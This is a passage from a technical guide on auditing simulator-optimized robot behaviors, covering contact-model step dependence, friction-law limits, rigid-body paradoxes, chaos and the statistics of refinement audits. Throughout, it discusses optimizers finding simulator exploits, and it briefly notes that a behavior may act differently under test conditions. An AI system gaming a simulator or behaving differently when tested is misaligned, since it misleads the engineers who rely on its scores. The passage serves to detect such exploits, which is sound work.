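which lies between zero and $\text{ERP}\cdot v$. The step has dropped out. With the default ERP and a landing speed of 2 meters per second, the body leaves the floor at anything from 0 to 0.4 meters per second and hops up to 8 millimeters. ODE recommends smaller steps against this false bounce. They do shrink the overlap, but once the steps are small, further refinement doesn't shrink the range of takeoff speeds. Each new step size just moves the landing to a different point within a step, and so picks another speed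 from the range.

Changing the step in the middle of a run also causes problems. ODE's manual warns against variable steps because a resting object sinks to a depth that depends on the step, so it jitters and may gain energy when the step changes. In the example above, the 10-kilogram body rests 4.9 millimeters deep at a step of 10 milliseconds. If the auditor switches to 1 millisecond just before a suspicious event, the floor becomes ten times stiffer while the body is still at that depth. The stored energy jumps from 0.24 to 2.4 joules, enough to throw the body about 2 centimeters above the floor if damping removes none of it.

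Some testers avoid these settings. RSL, the ETH Zurich laboratory that developed the simulator RaiSim, set ERP to zero in most of its engine comparison tests because the correction is not based on physics and adds artificial force. It also set CFM to zero. These choices make sense when comparing solvers, but an auditor who copied them would test the behavior under different contact settings from those it was optimized for.

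Other engines tie contact to the step in different ways. MuJoCo describes a contact by a damping ratio and a time constant, which sets how quickly the contact corrects an overlap. The default time constant is 20 milliseconds. According to MuJoCo's modeling guide, it should be at least twice the time step, and the engine enforces this minimum unless the user turns off a safety setting called refsafe. The default is therefore safe to refine from any step up to 10 milliseconds. But suppose a user asked for 4 milliseconds and ran the optimizer at a step of 10. The engine would really have used 20, and an audit would go as follows:

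| Step (ms) | Time constant used (ms) | Relative stiffness | Relative resting depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 16 | 0.0625 |
| 1.25 | 4 | 25 | 0.04 |

From the first three depths, the auditor would calculate an observed order of exactly two and an extrapolated depth of zero. Both results come from the minimum on the time constant. Once the step is below 2 milliseconds, the contact model no longer changes with the step, and ordinary refinement can begin.

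Changing the integrator can also change the stiffness of a contact. In September 2026, MuJoCo added an integrator called *discrete*, which solves for contact forces and the new velocities together. It softens a contact only if the contact's time constant multiplied by its damping ratio is less than one time step. At a step of 10 milliseconds, a contact with a time constant of 15 milliseconds and a damping ratio of 1 therefore keeps that time constant, while the older integrators raise it to 20 milliseconds. With the same model file, the contact is 1.8 times stiffer under the new integrator than under the older ones. The new integrator also adds damping that fades as the step shrinks.

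*ComFree-Sim* (Borse, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a simulator for graphics processors, divides the user's settings for stiffness and damping by the time step $h$, so a step ten times smaller makes both ten times larger. The damping needed to prevent oscillation grows only with the square root of the stiffness, so the actual damping grows faster than the damping needed. Reducing the step therefore makes contacts more sluggish in ComFree-Sim, but bouncier in ODE. Le Lidec and colleagues describe the same dependence on the step in the Baumgarte correction, a widely used correction for rigid contacts whose strength engines set in proportion to $1/h$.

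The simulated material can also depend on where an engine's solver stops. Some solvers for rigid contact keep bodies apart with a barrier, a repulsive force of $\kappa/\phi$ at a gap of $\phi$. *Irrotational Contact Fields* (Castro, Han and Masterjohn, 2023) points out that this contact is soft, although users may believe it is rigid. The solver lowers $\kappa$ as it iterates but can never bring it to zero. An object weighing 10 newtons would hover 0.1 millimeters above the floor if the solver stopped at a $\kappa$ of 0.001 joules, and 0.01 millimeters above it if the solver stopped at a tenth of that. A tighter solver tolerance therefore changes the material if it lets $\kappa$ fall further.

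### A limit that isn't the stated friction law

Some simulators converge well, but to different physics. The best-studied examples are convex contact models, which MuJoCo and the robotics toolkit Drake use. In each step, the simulator finds the contact forces by minimizing a bowl-shaped function, which has only one lowest point and therefore one solution. Coulomb's law of friction does not fit this form exactly, so the models alter it.

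The usual alteration makes the force between two surfaces depend on how fast they slide. Sliding at speed $|v_t|$ has the same effect as if the surfaces were also approaching each other at speed $\mu |v_t|$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. The simulator pushes them apart to prevent the imaginary collision, which explains the gap under sliding objects mentioned earlier. In the simplest rigid model, the gap of $h\mu|v_t|$ disappears as the step shrinks. But if the contact also has damping, the damper resists the imaginary approach as well. For SAP, an earlier convex model in Drake, Castro and colleagues give the gap as

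$$\text{gap} = \mu\,(h+\tau_d)\,|v_t|,$$

where $\tau_d$ is the dissipation time, the damping divided by the stiffness. It is a property of the contact and does not depend on the step.

With a friction coefficient of 0.7, a dissipation time of 1 millisecond and a sliding speed of 1 meter per second, the gap between the object and the surface is 7.7 millimeters at a step of 10 milliseconds. Halving the step three times reduces the gap to 4.2, 2.45 and 1.575 millimeters. The observed order is exactly one, and Richardson extrapolation gives a gap of 0.7 millimeters. The simulator does converge to that value, but under Coulomb's law the object would slide on the surface with no gap. With a dissipation time of 20 milliseconds, the gap would converge to 14 millimeters.

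Castro and colleagues developed two alternatives. Their *lagged* scheme calculates friction from the previous step's normal force, so sliding no longer affects the normal force and the gap disappears. Their *similar* scheme keeps friction and the normal force coupled. Its gap of $h\mu|v_t|$ vanishes with the step, but sliding also multiplies the contact's stiffness by $1 + \mu d_c |v_t|$, a factor that remains as the step shrinks, where $d_c$ is the contact's damping parameter.

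They compared the three schemes on a 1-kilogram box on a conveyor belt that moves back and forth once per second, by 0.2 meters to each side. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, friction can accelerate the box at no more than 6.9 m/s². The belt's acceleration peaks at 7.9 m/s², so the box slips during part of each cycle. Under the lagged scheme, the box never moved vertically and the floor force always equaled its weight. Under the other two, the box rose and fell as its sliding speed changed, and the floor force spiked whenever the box stopped sliding.

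Castro and colleagues then measured the error in the box's path at steps of 50, 10 and 2 milliseconds. The errors of the lagged and similar schemes kept falling in proportion to the step, but SAP's leveled off at the smallest step. The reference path came from the lagged scheme itself, at a step of 0.2 milliseconds, so the comparison isn't an independent check that the lagged scheme is right. The result is convincing because the formula for the gap predicts SAP's leftover error.

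The conveyor belt also suits the lagged scheme, because the normal force should stay constant, so using an old value does no harm. For a harder test, they threw a steel ball onto the floor at a horizontal speed of 2 meters per second. SAP's error again stopped shrinking, consistent with the formula, which predicts a gap of 1 millimeter even at a time step of zero.

The similar scheme shows that a simulation can converge to the wrong limit without the outcome score revealing it. With the belt study's damping parameter of 500 seconds per meter, a box sliding at 1 meter per second rests on a contact 351 times stiffer than the user specified. The box's path still converged, probably because the specified contact was already as stiff as steel. The box's weight compresses such a contact by only a micrometer, so making it stiffer hardly moves the box.

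The same flaw affected a grasping test in which a simulated robot hand held a bronze rod by friction and moved it around a small circle until the rod slipped out. At a step of 0.2 milliseconds, the altered stiffness added about 30 percent to the similar scheme's error in the time until the rod fell. At 10 milliseconds, the scheme's error was smaller than without damping, because the large step shortened the time and the altered stiffness lengthened it. An auditor who assumed that the smallest step gave the most accurate result could be wrong here.

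MuJoCo's developers regard both convex and rigid contact models as approximations of reality, and reject the premise that convex models merely approximate rigid contact. They argue that real materials deform, and that an object resting in a soft surface should rise slightly when someone pushes it sideways. This defense is fair when the rise is smaller than the dent the object has made, but less persuasive for a steel box on a steel belt, where a gap of 0.7 millimeters is hundreds of times larger than the dent. The developers also define their model in continuous time, so it has its own equations to converge to. Whether such a model is "consistent" therefore depends on which equations the user thinks it solves.

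Even the lagged scheme doesn't converge to Coulomb's law in its strict form, under which a firmly held object doesn't move at all. It replaces the jump between sticking and sliding with a steep curve, so that friction reaches a fraction

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}, \qquad s = \frac{|v_t|}{v_s},$$

of its maximum at sliding speed $|v_t|$. Castro and colleagues set $v_s$ to 0.1 millimeters per second. If a grasp needs half of the available friction, the object has to creep at 0.058 millimeters per second to produce it, or about 3.5 millimeters per minute. No reduction of the time step stops this creep.

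Other shortcuts have the same effect. In one of its friction options, ODE first calculates the normal forces as if there were no friction, then uses them to limit the friction forces. Where friction changes the normal forces, as it does for a leg that pushes diagonally against the ground, the limits stay wrong at any step size. *True Rigidity* (Drumwright, 2016) gives an example from event-driven simulation, which advances from one contact event to the next. An early method treated resting contact as a series of tiny collisions, which introduced an error that didn't disappear as the step size went to zero.

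### Rigid bodies with no solution, or several

Rigid contact follows a few simple rules, which Le Lidec and colleagues list as the Signorini condition, Coulomb's law and the maximum dissipation principle. Two bodies can't overlap. They can push each other apart but not pull, and only while they touch. Friction can be at most $\mu$ times the normal force. While the bodies slide, friction equals that maximum and opposes the sliding. Each rule is reasonable, but together they can contradict each other.

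The standard example is Painlevé's paradox. A stiff rod slides along the floor at an angle, with its lower end in front, like a piece of chalk pushed forward across a blackboard. Let $N$ be the floor's upward force on the rod, $m$ the rod's mass, $l$ half its length, $\theta$ its angle to the floor and $\dot\theta$ the speed at which it rotates. Newton's laws then give the upward acceleration of the lower end as

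$$a = \frac{N}{m}\left(1 + 3\cos^2\theta - 3\mu\sin\theta\cos\theta\right) + l\dot\theta^2\sin\theta - g.$$

The terms in parentheses describe how the floor's push affects the rod's lower end. The push lifts the whole rod, which accounts for the 1, and turns the lower end upward, which accounts for the $3\cos^2\theta$. But a larger normal force also increases friction, which turns the lower end down into the floor. If friction is high enough, the sum in parentheses becomes negative, and the harder the floor pushes, the faster the lower end accelerates downward.

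If the rod is also rotating slowly, gravity outweighs the term with $\dot\theta^2$, and no force can keep the rod out of the floor, so the equations have no solution. If it is rotating quickly, they have two solutions, and the rules don't favor either. In one, the floor exerts no force and the lower end lifts off. In the other, the floor pushes with exactly the force that cancels the upward acceleration, and the rod stays in contact.

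The expression in parentheses can be negative only if the friction coefficient exceeds 4/3, which is higher than for most pairs of materials. As friction increases, the expression first becomes negative at an angle of about 63 degrees. The threshold is lower for a body with its mass closer to the middle. If the moment of inertia is three-eighths of the uniform rod's, the threshold is 0.75, which rubber feet can easily exceed.

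Castro and colleagues simulated a half-meter rod weighing 0.3 kilograms, with a friction coefficient of 2.3, a starting angle of 30 degrees and a speed of 10 meters per second. At 30 degrees, the floor's push accelerates the rod's tip upward by only 0.26 times the force divided by the rod's mass, so the floor has to push with nearly four times the rod's weight. Friction tilts the rod upward, and this factor falls to zero at 32.6 degrees. The force needed to keep the rod out of the floor can grow without limit as the rod approaches that angle.

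Rigid-body theory avoids the paradox by allowing impulses, which change velocities instantly. The rod jams and stops sliding as if it had hit something, although there was no collision. Real materials deform instead. Castro and colleagues modeled this with a contact as stiff as steel and a time step of 0.1 microseconds. The rod's lower end sank in until it stopped sliding, stuck for about 0.2 milliseconds, and then the rod jumped into the air. The lagged scheme missed such impacts at steps above 1 millisecond. An audit that started at 4 milliseconds could therefore show a stable slide in two or three runs, then a sudden jump.

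Simultaneous collisions can also have more than one possible outcome. Suppose a ball rolls at 1 meter per second toward two resting balls that touch each other, all with equal masses and perfectly elastic. If the simulator handles the collisions one after the other, the first two balls end up at rest and the last one leaves at 1 meter per second. If it solves both contacts together with the usual bounce rule, the first ball rolls back at 1/3 meter per second and the other two leave together at 2/3 meter per second. Both outcomes conserve momentum and energy.

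If the two resting balls are 1 millimeter apart, a simulator with a step of 10 milliseconds may handle both collisions in the same step, whereas one with a step of 0.1 milliseconds can separate them. The result changes from 2/3 to 1 at some step size in between, and a smaller gap moves the change to a smaller step. With no gap, the change may never happen. MuJoCo's documentation describes the general problem, which is that the solution for a rigid model with several simultaneous contacts can depend on exactly how one takes the continuous-time limit.

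Different sets of contact forces can produce the same motion. A rigid table that weighs 400 newtons can stand with 100 newtons on each of its four legs, or with 200 newtons on each of two diagonally opposite legs and nothing on the others. Le Lidec and colleagues note that robots often have contacts of this kind. An outcome score that penalizes high forces on the feet may therefore change with the time step or the solver even if the robot moves in the same way. Letting the contacts give slightly makes the forces unique, because each force then depends on how far its contact is compressed.

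### What the convergence theorems prove

The best-known schemes for rigid contact do converge. Stewart and Trinkle, and later Anitescu and Potra, developed time-stepping schemes that calculate impulses over a whole step instead of forces at an instant. Many engines, including ODE, build on these schemes. According to Drumwright, their inventors proved that the contact forces never add energy, and that each step has a solution if the contact constraints are independent of each other. Stewart then proved that the simulated motion converges to a solution of the continuous equations as the step goes to zero. His proof covers Painlevé's rod because those equations allow velocities to jump.

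Stewart's theorem covers only collisions without bounce, and it establishes convergence only for a subsequence of the step sizes. That is, from any series of ever smaller steps, one can pick out infinitely many whose results approach a solution. The results at $h$, $h/4$ and $h/16$ might approach one solution while those at $h/2$, $h/8$ and $h/32$ approach another, and the theorem would still hold. If the continuous equations have only one solution, every such selection approaches it, so the whole series converges. But for the rod and the three balls, uniqueness is in doubt.

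Drumwright lists further assumptions behind the proofs of convergence and of methods that correct overlap. Some require the contact problem in each step to have a unique solution. Others require the distance between two bodies to change smoothly as they move, which fails at the edges and corners of a box. MuJoCo's developers similarly criticize the result for a single contact, saying it rests on assumptions about the applied forces that are "not necessarily realistic".

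The theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence either. The formula $S(h) \approx S_0 + C\,h^p$ requires one, so a proof that the results eventually approach a solution does not justify the extrapolation or the error band. This supports Drumwright's main objection that, although the schemes converge, nobody can determine when they have mostly converged. Contact problems with known solutions would help, but Drumwright knew of none for rigid bodies with flat faces and sharp edges.

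Drumwright simulated a ball flying toward a stationary box with both schemes. Neither gave qualitatively correct motion until the step was one-eighth of the original. In an audit with steps from $h$ to $h/8$, the first three runs would have been wrong, and any observed order calculated from them would have been meaningless. One reason for the errors is that these schemes must fix at the start of a step which contacts will apply throughout it, so they may block a movement that should be possible.

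The theorems also apply only to the schemes as published, with every step solved completely. An engine that stops its solver early, replaces the friction cone with a pyramid or corrects overlap with a fixed ERP uses a different scheme, which needs its own proof. Whatever the objects' shapes and materials, the evidence for convergence has to come from refinement data for that engine and scene.

### What an auditor can do

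For settings that depend on the step, the auditor should calculate the stiffness and damping at the optimizer's original step, then convert them back into the engine's settings for each smaller one. For the floor in the first example, with 20,000 newtons per meter and 200 newton-seconds per meter, the ODE settings would be:

| Step (ms) | ERP | CFM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.00250 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.00333 |
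| 2.5 | 0.200 | 0.00400 |
| 1.25 | 0.111 | 0.00444 |

In ComFree-Sim, the auditor would halve both user settings whenever the step is halved. In MuJoCo, the auditor should keep the time constant that the engine used. If the user asked for 4 milliseconds and the engine raised it to 20, the auditor should enter 20 for every run. MuJoCo also accepts stiffness and damping directly, and Rapier's *integration parameters* use a natural frequency in hertz and a damping ratio. None of these settings is defined relative to the step.

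Conversions between engines also need checking. When the simulator Newton uses MuJoCo as its solver, it converts stiffness and damping into a time constant and a damping ratio. According to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* page, it uses MuJoCo's defaults if either the stiffness or the damping is zero or negative. A user who specifies a stiff contact with no damping would get the default contact instead.

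When CFM is zero, the contact has no finite stiffness to preserve. The auditor can cap the speed at which ODE pushes bodies apart, which is unlimited by default, or replace the rigid contact with a stiff spring. In simulations of objects piled in a box, Castro and colleagues found that a stiffness of $10^5$ to $10^6$ newtons per meter was enough to stand in for rigid contact in typical robotics. Either change alters the simulator, so the auditor has to re-run the behavior at the original time step before reducing it. If the score collapses at the original step, the behavior depended on the original contact settings.

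If the simulator converges to the wrong friction law, reducing the time step further doesn't help, and the auditor has to compare contact models. A simple way to check for this is to log the gap between sliding surfaces at several step sizes and extrapolate to a step size of zero. In the earlier example, dividing the remaining gap of 0.7 millimeters by the friction coefficient and the sliding speed gives the dissipation time of 1 millisecond. The auditor can then reduce the dissipation time or run the behavior under the lagged scheme, which Drake includes. A gap of 0.7 millimeters hardly matters for a robot pushing a crate, but it could affect whether a sliding part catches on a ledge half a millimeter high.

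For rigid contact, the auditor can first check the recorded motion for warning signs. At each sliding contact, the auditor can use the engine's matrices to compute the quantity in parentheses in the rod's equation, which shows how the contact point responds to a harder push. If this quantity is close to zero or negative, the rigid equations are near Painlevé's paradox. For simultaneous collisions, the auditor can shift the bodies by a fraction of a millimeter so that they touch in a different order, and check whether the outcome changes.

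If either test suggests a problem, the auditor can replace rigid contacts with springs and take the limits in step size and stiffness separately. At a fixed stiffness of $10^5$ newtons per meter, the auditor reduces the step until the score stops changing, then repeats this at $10^6$ and $10^7$. The steps must be short enough to resolve the contact's vibration. A 0.3-kilogram body on a contact of $10^5$ newtons per meter vibrates about once every 11 milliseconds, so taking twenty steps per vibration requires a step of about 0.5 milliseconds. At $10^7$ newtons per meter, the step must be about 0.05 milliseconds. An error-controlled integrator such as *CENIC* can choose these steps automatically.

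If the settled scores agree across the three stiffnesses, the behavior has a meaningful rigid limit. If they keep changing, the outcome depends on how the materials deform, and the auditor needs the measured stiffness of the real parts.

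## When does a physically sound behavior fail the audit?

A behavior can fail a refinement audit even if it doesn't depend on numerical error. The usual reason is that the system is chaotic, so the tiny differences introduced by changing the time step grow exponentially and produce a different motion. The auditor may also have changed something besides the time step, or replayed recorded motor commands for a behavior that needs feedback.

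### How quickly two runs separate

In a chaotic system, two runs that start a small distance $\delta_0$ apart separate roughly as

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

until the distance is as large as the motion allows. The growth rate $\lambda$ is the system's largest Lyapunov exponent. An error takes a time of $\ln(\delta/\delta_0)/\lambda$ to grow from $\delta_0$ to $\delta$.

Suppose errors grow exponentially at a rate $\lambda$ of 5 per second, and the first steps of a simulation misplace a robot's foot by one micrometer. The error reaches 10 centimeters after 2.3 seconds. With a first-order integrator, halving the step halves the initial error, which delays the divergence by only $\ln 2/5$, or 0.14 seconds. With fourth-order Runge-Kutta, the delay is 0.55 seconds. To keep the foot within 10 centimeters for twice as long, a first-order integrator would need a step 100,000 times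 smaller. However small the step, rounding limits this time to about 7 seconds, because a double-precision position near 1 meter is off by about $10^{-16}$ meters.

*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the Lyapunov time, $1/\lambda$, as the horizon beyond which predictions become meaningless. In the example, the Lyapunov time is 0.2 seconds, and the prediction lasts more than eleven times that long only because the initial error is so small.

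Growth this fast is realistic for trained robots. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) trained policies for several dm_control tasks with three learning algorithms. When they changed a walker's starting torso angle by 0.0005 degrees, its motion clearly diverged after about 50 decisions, and its total reward changed. All three algorithms produced chaotic motion in the walker and in a running "cheetah". With the motors off, the exponent was zero, so the chaos came from the policies. For one algorithm, the walking exponent was 0.161, apparently per decision, which would be about 6.5 per second at a control period of 25 milliseconds.

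The exponent $\lambda$ also depends on the machine. Ramesh and Ravindran (2022), in *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured it for trained policies on robots without contact. It was negative for a cart balancing one pole, so small errors died out, but positive for carts with two or three poles. An auditor therefore has to measure $\lambda$ for the frozen policy. To do this, the auditor runs two copies at the same time step from starting states a micrometer apart, plots the logarithm of the distance between them against time, and takes the slope as $\lambda$.

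Contact can make two runs diverge much more abruptly. Chung and Pollard pushed a simulated cube across flat ground in many directions and recorded which face ended on top. Similar pushes below about 50 newtons mostly left the same face on top. Stronger pushes threw the cube into the air, and the regular pattern of outcomes broke up into small patches, probably because the result depended on exactly how the cube landed.

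Corless (2025), in *Numerical Methods for Chaotic ODE*, warns that a fixed step can create chaos in a system that has none, and that an implicit integrator can suppress real chaos. If the Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ is positive at step size $h$ but negative at $h/4$ and $h/8$, the original step size probably caused the apparent chaos.

### Why the score may not settle either

A total score can be almost as hard to pin down as a path. Suppose the score adds up the rewards of all decisions and gives each decision $\gamma$ times the weight of the one before. Two runs that start $\delta$ apart, in suitable units, stay similar for about $T = \ln(1/\delta)/\lambda$ decisions. Everything after that can differ completely, and it carries a weight of about

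$$\gamma^T = \delta^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the walker's exponent of 0.161, $\alpha$ is 0.062, so halving the initial error reduces the possible difference in score by only 4 percent. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023), cited by Young and Pugeault, proves a result with the same exponent for small changes to a policy's parameters. The scores of single runs at $h$, $h/2$, $h/4$ and $h/8$ may therefore vary irregularly, with no usable order of convergence.

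### What to compare instead

Corless solved the Lorenz equations, a standard chaotic system with three variables, at tolerances of $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-9}$. After 50 time units, the first variable was 2.04 in one run and −3.41 in the other, and no digit of the other two variables agreed. But the plots of the two runs looked the same, because both paths visited the same regions about equally often. He recommends solving chaotic problems more than once with different tolerances and comparing statistics such as how often the path visits each region.

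For a yes-or-no outcome, the success rate over many slightly different starts is the statistic to compare. For steady motion such as walking, long-run averages of speed or energy use are more informative than the final position. If the task allows only one start, small random pushes during the run can provide the variation instead. The whole distribution of scores is useful as well as the mean, because if a robot either walks 10 meters or falls at once, its average distance matches neither result.

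Comparing rates takes many runs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5 percent significance level, the auditor needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs at each step size. For 90 and 80 percent, this is $7.84 \times 0.25/0.01$, or 196.

| Success rates to tell apart | Runs per step size |
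|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 17 |
| 90% and 70% | 59 |
| 90% and 80% | 196 |
| 90% and 85% | about 680 |

With only 50 runs at each step size, the auditor would miss a drop from 90 to 80 percent about seven times in ten. Doing 200 runs at $h$ and 200 at $h/8$ takes as much computing as 1,800 runs at $h$. Even then, a nonsignificant difference doesn't prove that the rates are equal. If both are 90 percent in 200 runs, the true difference could still be almost 6 percentage points in either direction, so a pass rule that allows a drop of 5 points would need more runs.

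Using the same starts at every step size helps less than usual here. If 11 percent of starts changed from success to failure and 1 percent changed the other way, about 90 starts would be enough. But in a strongly chaotic system, two runs from the same start at different step sizes soon differ as much as two runs from different starts, and the number of starts needed goes back up to about 200.

### Scores that were lucky

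Chaos combined with selection causes a false alarm that looks much like an exploit. Suppose a thousand candidate gaits are equally good. Each covers 10 meters on average, but chaotic differences between runs give a standard deviation of 1 meter. An optimizer that runs each candidate once and keeps the best will report about 13.2 meters. When the auditor reruns the winner at half the time step, it will cover about 10 meters, because the new run is unlikely to be as lucky as the one that was selected.

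The original step didn't favor this gait, so a smaller one has nothing to correct. The auditor can check this by keeping the original step and moving the robot's start by a micrometer, which also reduces the distance to about 10 meters. The auditor should therefore compare the runs at smaller steps with the average of many nudged runs at $h$, not with the winning score from the search.

### Does a true path stay near the simulated one?

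In a chaotic system, a simulated path soon diverges from the true path with the same starting point. But a true path with a slightly different starting point may stay close to the simulated one for a long time, which mathematicians call shadowing. This is one reason to trust a chaotic simulation. If such a path exists, the simulated behavior is possible under the stated equations, but from a slightly different start.

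The same idea applies to exploits. Under Euler's method, a weight on a spring gains energy and spirals outward. This simulated path has no shadow because energy stays constant along every true path, so no small change to the start would produce a true path that follows it.

Shadows don't always exist, though. According to Corless, they exist for "generic" systems, but usually nobody knows whether a given system is generic. *Obstructions to shadowing when a Lyapunov exponent fluctuates about zero* describes how shadowing can fail when errors in some direction shrink for a while and then start to grow. According to that paper, the problem is likely to be common in systems with many dimensions. But *Shadowing high-dimensional Hamiltonian systems* reports long-lasting shadows for 25 bodies moving under softened gravity, a system with 150 dimensions. Neither result covers robots that hit the ground.

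Even a true path that shadows a simulated one perfectly may be untypical. *On the probability of finding a nonphysical solution through shadowing* (Chandramoorthy and Wang, 2020) shows this with the tent map, which turns a number $x$ between 0 and 2 into $2x$ if $x$ is below 1, and into $4-2x$ otherwise. A typical path spends half its time below 1. To represent a small error in the equations, they moved the map's peak slightly, for example from 1 to 1.1. The true path that shadows a typical path of this altered map spends 55 percent of its time below 1. So a simulation can have a true path near it whose long-run averages differ from those an experiment would show.

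Chandramoorthy and Wang conclude that long-run averages from chaotic simulations can't be trusted without further evidence. Corless writes that they are almost always reliable, although he calls the reason an open problem. The tent map is very different from a walking robot, so it shows only that the averages can be wrong. An auditor can test a single behavior directly by comparing its averages at several time steps, without settling the general question.

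### Randomizing the time step

Nudging the start raises the question of how large the nudges should be. Abdulle and Garegnani (2018), in *Random time step probabilistic methods for uncertainty quantification*, randomize the steps themselves and match the randomness to the integrator's accuracy. For an integrator of order $q$, one of their schemes draws each step at random between

$$h - h^{\,q+1/2} \quad\text{and}\quad h + h^{\,q+1/2}.$$

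When the average step $h$ is 10 milliseconds, the steps range from 9 to 11 milliseconds with Euler's method but vary by only a nanosecond with fourth-order Runge-Kutta. The formula sets how fast this random variation shrinks with $h$, but the variation's overall size depends on the unit of time, so an auditor would have to calibrate it.

The spread of an ensemble of such runs estimates the numerical error. On the Lorenz equations, the spread followed the true error better than a standard estimate that compares a first-order integrator with a second-order one. The method also preserves quantities that the underlying integrator preserves. In a simulation of two orbiting bodies, it kept the angular momentum constant for about 636 orbits, while adding random noise to the positions and velocities did not. This matters in an audit because such noise can add energy to the simulation.

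Each run takes as much computation as an ordinary one and is no more accurate. The proofs also assume that the rates of change vary smoothly enough with the state, which rules out rigid impacts. In engines such as ODE, contacts get stiffer as the step shrinks, so random steps would also make the material's stiffness vary randomly.

An ensemble at a single average step can't expose every exploit either. Randomizing the steps disrupts an exploit that depends on exact timing, such as a ball passing through a wall between two collision checks, but it doesn't remove a steady false energy gain. For the weight on a spring with Euler steps averaging 0.1 seconds, the energy after 100 steps averages 2.80 times its starting value, compared with 2.70 for fixed steps. To expose this kind of gain, the auditor has to repeat the ensemble at smaller average steps.

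### Mistakes in the audit

A policy can also fail because the auditor lets its inputs or control period change with the time step. For example, if a program calculates a joint's speed by dividing its movement over the last step by a fixed 2 milliseconds, the policy receives only a quarter of the true speed when the step is 0.5 milliseconds.

Such a mistake usually shows up in the first few decisions. The policy's first inputs should be identical at every step size. By the second decision, the inputs at $h$ and $h/2$ should differ only by the integrator's error over one control period. With a first-order integrator, the difference between $h/2$ and $h/4$ should be about half the difference between $h$ and $h/2$. If a speed is wrong or a delay is missing, the difference doesn't shrink and may grow. The auditor should also log the simulated time of each decision to confirm that the control period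 stayed the same.

Replaying recorded commands open-loop, without feedback, causes a different false alarm. When a pole 1 meter long with its weight at the top is near upright, small errors in its angle grow exponentially, with an exponent of about 3.1 per second, so an error of a millionth of a radian reaches a tenth of a radian in 3.7 seconds. The system isn't chaotic, but *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* notes that an unstable balance point is enough to make the exponent positive. The policy corrects these errors as it runs, so if it keeps balancing at every step size, the behavior is sound even if the recorded commands fail after four seconds.

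Researchers who compare simulators with real robots keep such replays short for a similar reason. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) applied the motor torques measured on a jumping two-legged robot to its simulated version. They compared the two for only 50 milliseconds around the landing, so that errors in the robot model would have little time to build up. At an exponent of 5 per second, an error grows by 28 percent in that time.

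### Telling the cases apart

Suppose a behavior succeeded at $h$ and failed at $h/4$. The auditor can find the reason in this order:

1. Compare the policy's inputs and decision times over the first few decisions at $h$, $h/2$ and $h/4$. If the differences don't shrink with the step, fix the setup and start again. The same goes for contact settings that the engine defines per step.
2. Run the behavior about 200 times at $h$ with tiny changes to the start. A low success rate means that the behavior was already fragile at the optimizer's own step.
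3. Repeat these runs at $h/4$ and $h/8$. If the success rate stays the same, the original failure was a false alarm. If it drops, the result depends on the step.
4. After a drop, use short restarts from a reference run to find where the coarse simulation goes wrong. An exploit should produce errors that repeatedly favor the score, such as unexplained energy at every footstep. In a sound chaotic motion, the errors should be small and have no consistent effect on the score.

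The results might look like this:

| | Exploit | Fragile behavior | Faulty audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in nudged runs at $h$ | 95% | 55% | 95% |
| Success in nudged runs at $h/4$ | 5% | 53% | 0% |
| Difference in early inputs when the step is halved | halves | halves | stays the same |
| Unexplained energy in short restarts | mostly positive | either sign | either sign |

A fragile behavior can also be an exploit. A drop in its success rate from 55 percent at $h$ to 5 percent at $h/4$ would still count against it. A smaller drop, such as from 90 to 75 percent, may mean the behavior is real but benefits somewhat from step error. In that case, the rate at the smallest step is the better estimate of its true success rate.

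### Should a fragile behavior be rejected anyway?

The case for rejecting such a behavior is that no real robot starts within a micrometer of its planned position. Young and Pugeault argue that chaotic policies are unsafe even when their average reward is high, because a single inaccurate sensor reading can change everything that follows. They also show that some of this fragility is avoidable. When they penalized diverging predictions during training, the exponent of a standing walker fell from 0.169 to 0.065, while its reward fell only from 973 to 962 out of a possible 1,000. The exponent fell less for a walking robot, from 0.161 to 0.141 with no loss of reward, and the cheetah improved modestly but lost about 8 percent of its reward.

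A chaotic behavior may be worth keeping because real motion can be chaotic too. *Chaos in a double pendulum* (Shinbrot, Grebogi and colleagues, 1992) studied chaos in a machine with just two swinging arms. Acosta and colleagues compared three simulators with 550 real tosses of an acrylic cube, and some of the simulated cubes settled on a different face from the real one. Reducing the step below 0.7 milliseconds did not improve the predictions. A rule against chaos would also have rejected every walker and cheetah policy that Young and Pugeault trained by standard methods. Chaotic motion can still produce a predictable result. One of their algorithms kept a pole balanced with slightly chaotic movements, yet small changes to the starting conditions had no lasting effect on the reward.

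The success rate under realistic disturbances is therefore a better basis for the decision than the exponent. If a robot's position is uncertain by a millimeter, the auditor should vary the starting position by a millimeter. At an exponent of 5 per second, that error grows to 10 centimeters in 0.9 seconds, well before a micrometer of step error would matter. A behavior that still succeeds 90 percent of the time may be good enough for sorting parcels, where the robot can try again, but not for carrying a person down a staircase. If the rate is too low, the engineer should reject the behavior and record the reason as fragility, because calling it an exploit would lead someone to look for a simulator fault.

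## How can a behavior pass the audit and still be an exploit?

A refinement audit exposes only errors that change with the time step, the solver tolerance or the integrator. An exploit can pass because its advantage comes from an unrealistic rule in the simulator, because every run contains the same fault, or because the flaw appears only between the moments the simulator checks. It can also pass by chance, which becomes likely when an optimizer produces thousands of exploits. A behavior may also act differently under test conditions. Researchers have documented some of these problems in physics simulators, but the evidence for others comes only from theory or other kinds of tests.

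### Unrealistic rules

A 2019 competition for navigation programs used Habitat, a simulator of building interiors. Its agents slid along walls they ran into, whereas a real robot with bump sensors stops. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, measured the effect of this difference. They trained nine agents to reach a given point by turning 30 degrees or moving forward 25 centimeters at a time. They tested each agent on a wheeled robot in a real room and in a simulated copy made from a 3D scan.

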